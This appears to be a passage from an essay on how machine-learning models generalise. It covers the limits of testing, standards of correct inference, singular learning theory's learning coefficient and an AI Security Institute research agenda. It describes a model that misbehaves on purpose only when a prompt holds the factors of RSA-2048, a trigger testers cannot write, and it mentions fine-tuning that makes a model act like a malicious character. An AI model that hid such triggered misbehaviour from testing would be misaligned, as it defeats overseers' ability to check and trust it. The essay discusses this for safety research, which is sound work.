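Another commenter wondered about using smoothed analysis, in which computer scientists make small random changes to an input and average an algorithm's performance over the changed inputs. If a model's average error were small around every possible input, the model could not fail across a region of similar inputs, though it could still fail on a single input. The commenter did not prove that anyone can guarantee such a small average error.

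A model could misbehave only when a prompt contains the two factors of RSA-2048. It could recognise the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't write the prompt unless they can factor the number. Ordinary mistakes have no tendency to fall on inputs that testers can't produce, but a model that errs on purpose would have a reason to choose those inputs.

The limits of testing are therefore a more serious problem for the strong claim than the bias of the shaping procedure is. Shaping and testing may well be enough for a camera that inspects the same product in the same factory every day, but if a single deliberate error by a system could be disastrous, developers also need some other way to rule such errors out.

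### What counts as generalising correctly

Developers can't choose a learner's bias without some standard of correct generalisation. Events seem to supply one for forecasts, but a single event may not show whether a forecast was reasonable. Norton distinguishes losing a sensible bet from making a bet that the facts never warranted. If a forecaster predicts snow this winter and none falls, that may be bad luck in a stable climate, but in a warming climate the forecast relied on a pattern that no longer holds. Only more winters or knowledge of the climate would show whether the forecast was unlucky or unwarranted.

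The standard for judging actions is usually what people intended. The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin, so it was a mistake for the agent to run past it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a model-relative justification, which provides a third standard, but somebody still has to choose the model.

None of these standards settles every case. In the discussion of *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden and a commenter disagreed about whether a good predictor should allow for the possibility that it is in a simulation. Finnveden wanted to define optimal performance so that the predictor knows whether it is in one. He feared that a predictor in the real world might otherwise give power to simulators who don't exist. The commenter thought an AI that assumes it isn't in a simulation is defective, because people shouldn't build in assumptions they think might be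 false. Finnveden replied that with unlimited data a predictor would see any simulators intervene, though he agreed that in practice nobody can guarantee such data.

Developers could shape a network to behave in either way and test whether it did, but neither shaping nor testing would show them which behaviour is correct. To decide that, they need a view about good inference, either from a theory or from human judgement. Most uses of AI don't raise this question, so this need limits the strong claim less than the possibility of deliberate errors does.

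### Theories of how actual learners generalise

A theory of the learners people actually train would fall between an idealised theory of induction and trial and error. It would describe how architecture, data and training method determine what a network does on new inputs, without implying that the network's inferences are correct. Developers could then sometimes trust untested behaviour because they understood what produced it. They already do this with convolution, which applies the same filter at every position in an image, so they don't have to test the filter at each one.

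The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has published an agenda for this kind of research. The agenda, *Learning Theory*, starts from the premise that inductive biases, not the training loss, govern how a model acts on unfamiliar inputs. It describes most current explanations of failure on such inputs, like "the model latched onto a brittle shortcut", as stories made up afterwards, and calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure.

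One candidate is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many settings of the weights express the same function. It measures the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of a solution's loss. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well as the solution.

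For Bayesian inference from n examples, the posterior weight of the region around a solution is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ),

where L is the solution's average loss, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose two solutions have the same loss and coefficients of 3 and 5. After 1,000 examples, the solution with the smaller coefficient has about 1,000², or a million, times the weight of the other, apart from constant factors. If the other solution's loss is lower by 0.01, it overtakes after about 1,460 examples. The theory can therefore explain why a learner might switch abruptly from one solution to another as data accumulate.

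The three-bit example shows a limit of this measure. The forecast is again w1·x1 + w2·x2, with squared loss. The settings with loss below ε form a strip along the line of perfect fits, w1 + w2 = 1, with a width proportional to √ε. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 everywhere on the line, including the points for y = x1 and y = x2, so it can't distinguish between the two rules. It helps to predict behaviour on new inputs only when the competing solutions have different coefficients.

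The formula is also a result about Bayesian inference, which gradient descent only roughly resembles. AISI cites work on measuring the coefficient in neural networks, but says it is an open problem whether these measurements can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

Researchers also study how data shape a network's internal structure. AISI recommends work by Lehalleur and co-authors (2025) on this subject and cites them on "deep" patterns in data, which a network encodes robustly and uses as building blocks for other patterns. If researchers could identify these patterns, they might learn why training on a few thousand bad answers can make a model act like a malicious character it learned in pre-training. AISI reports that researchers still lack systematic methods for identifying them.

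The agenda's most ambitious question about data is whether one could work backwards from the properties wanted in a model to the training data that would produce them. AISI knows of no earlier work on this. Even the order of the data may matter, and ten blocks of training text can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, far too many to try.

AISI still includes two questions about ideal theories. The first is whether anyone can devise a prior that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but that a computer can use for learning and planning in a reasonable time. The second is how to get guarantees that hold despite "traps", situations in which one wrong action does irreversible harm. AISI proposes password-guessing games as the standard test, and a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 is waiting for a password of this kind. AISI lists both questions among those with no known earlier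 work.
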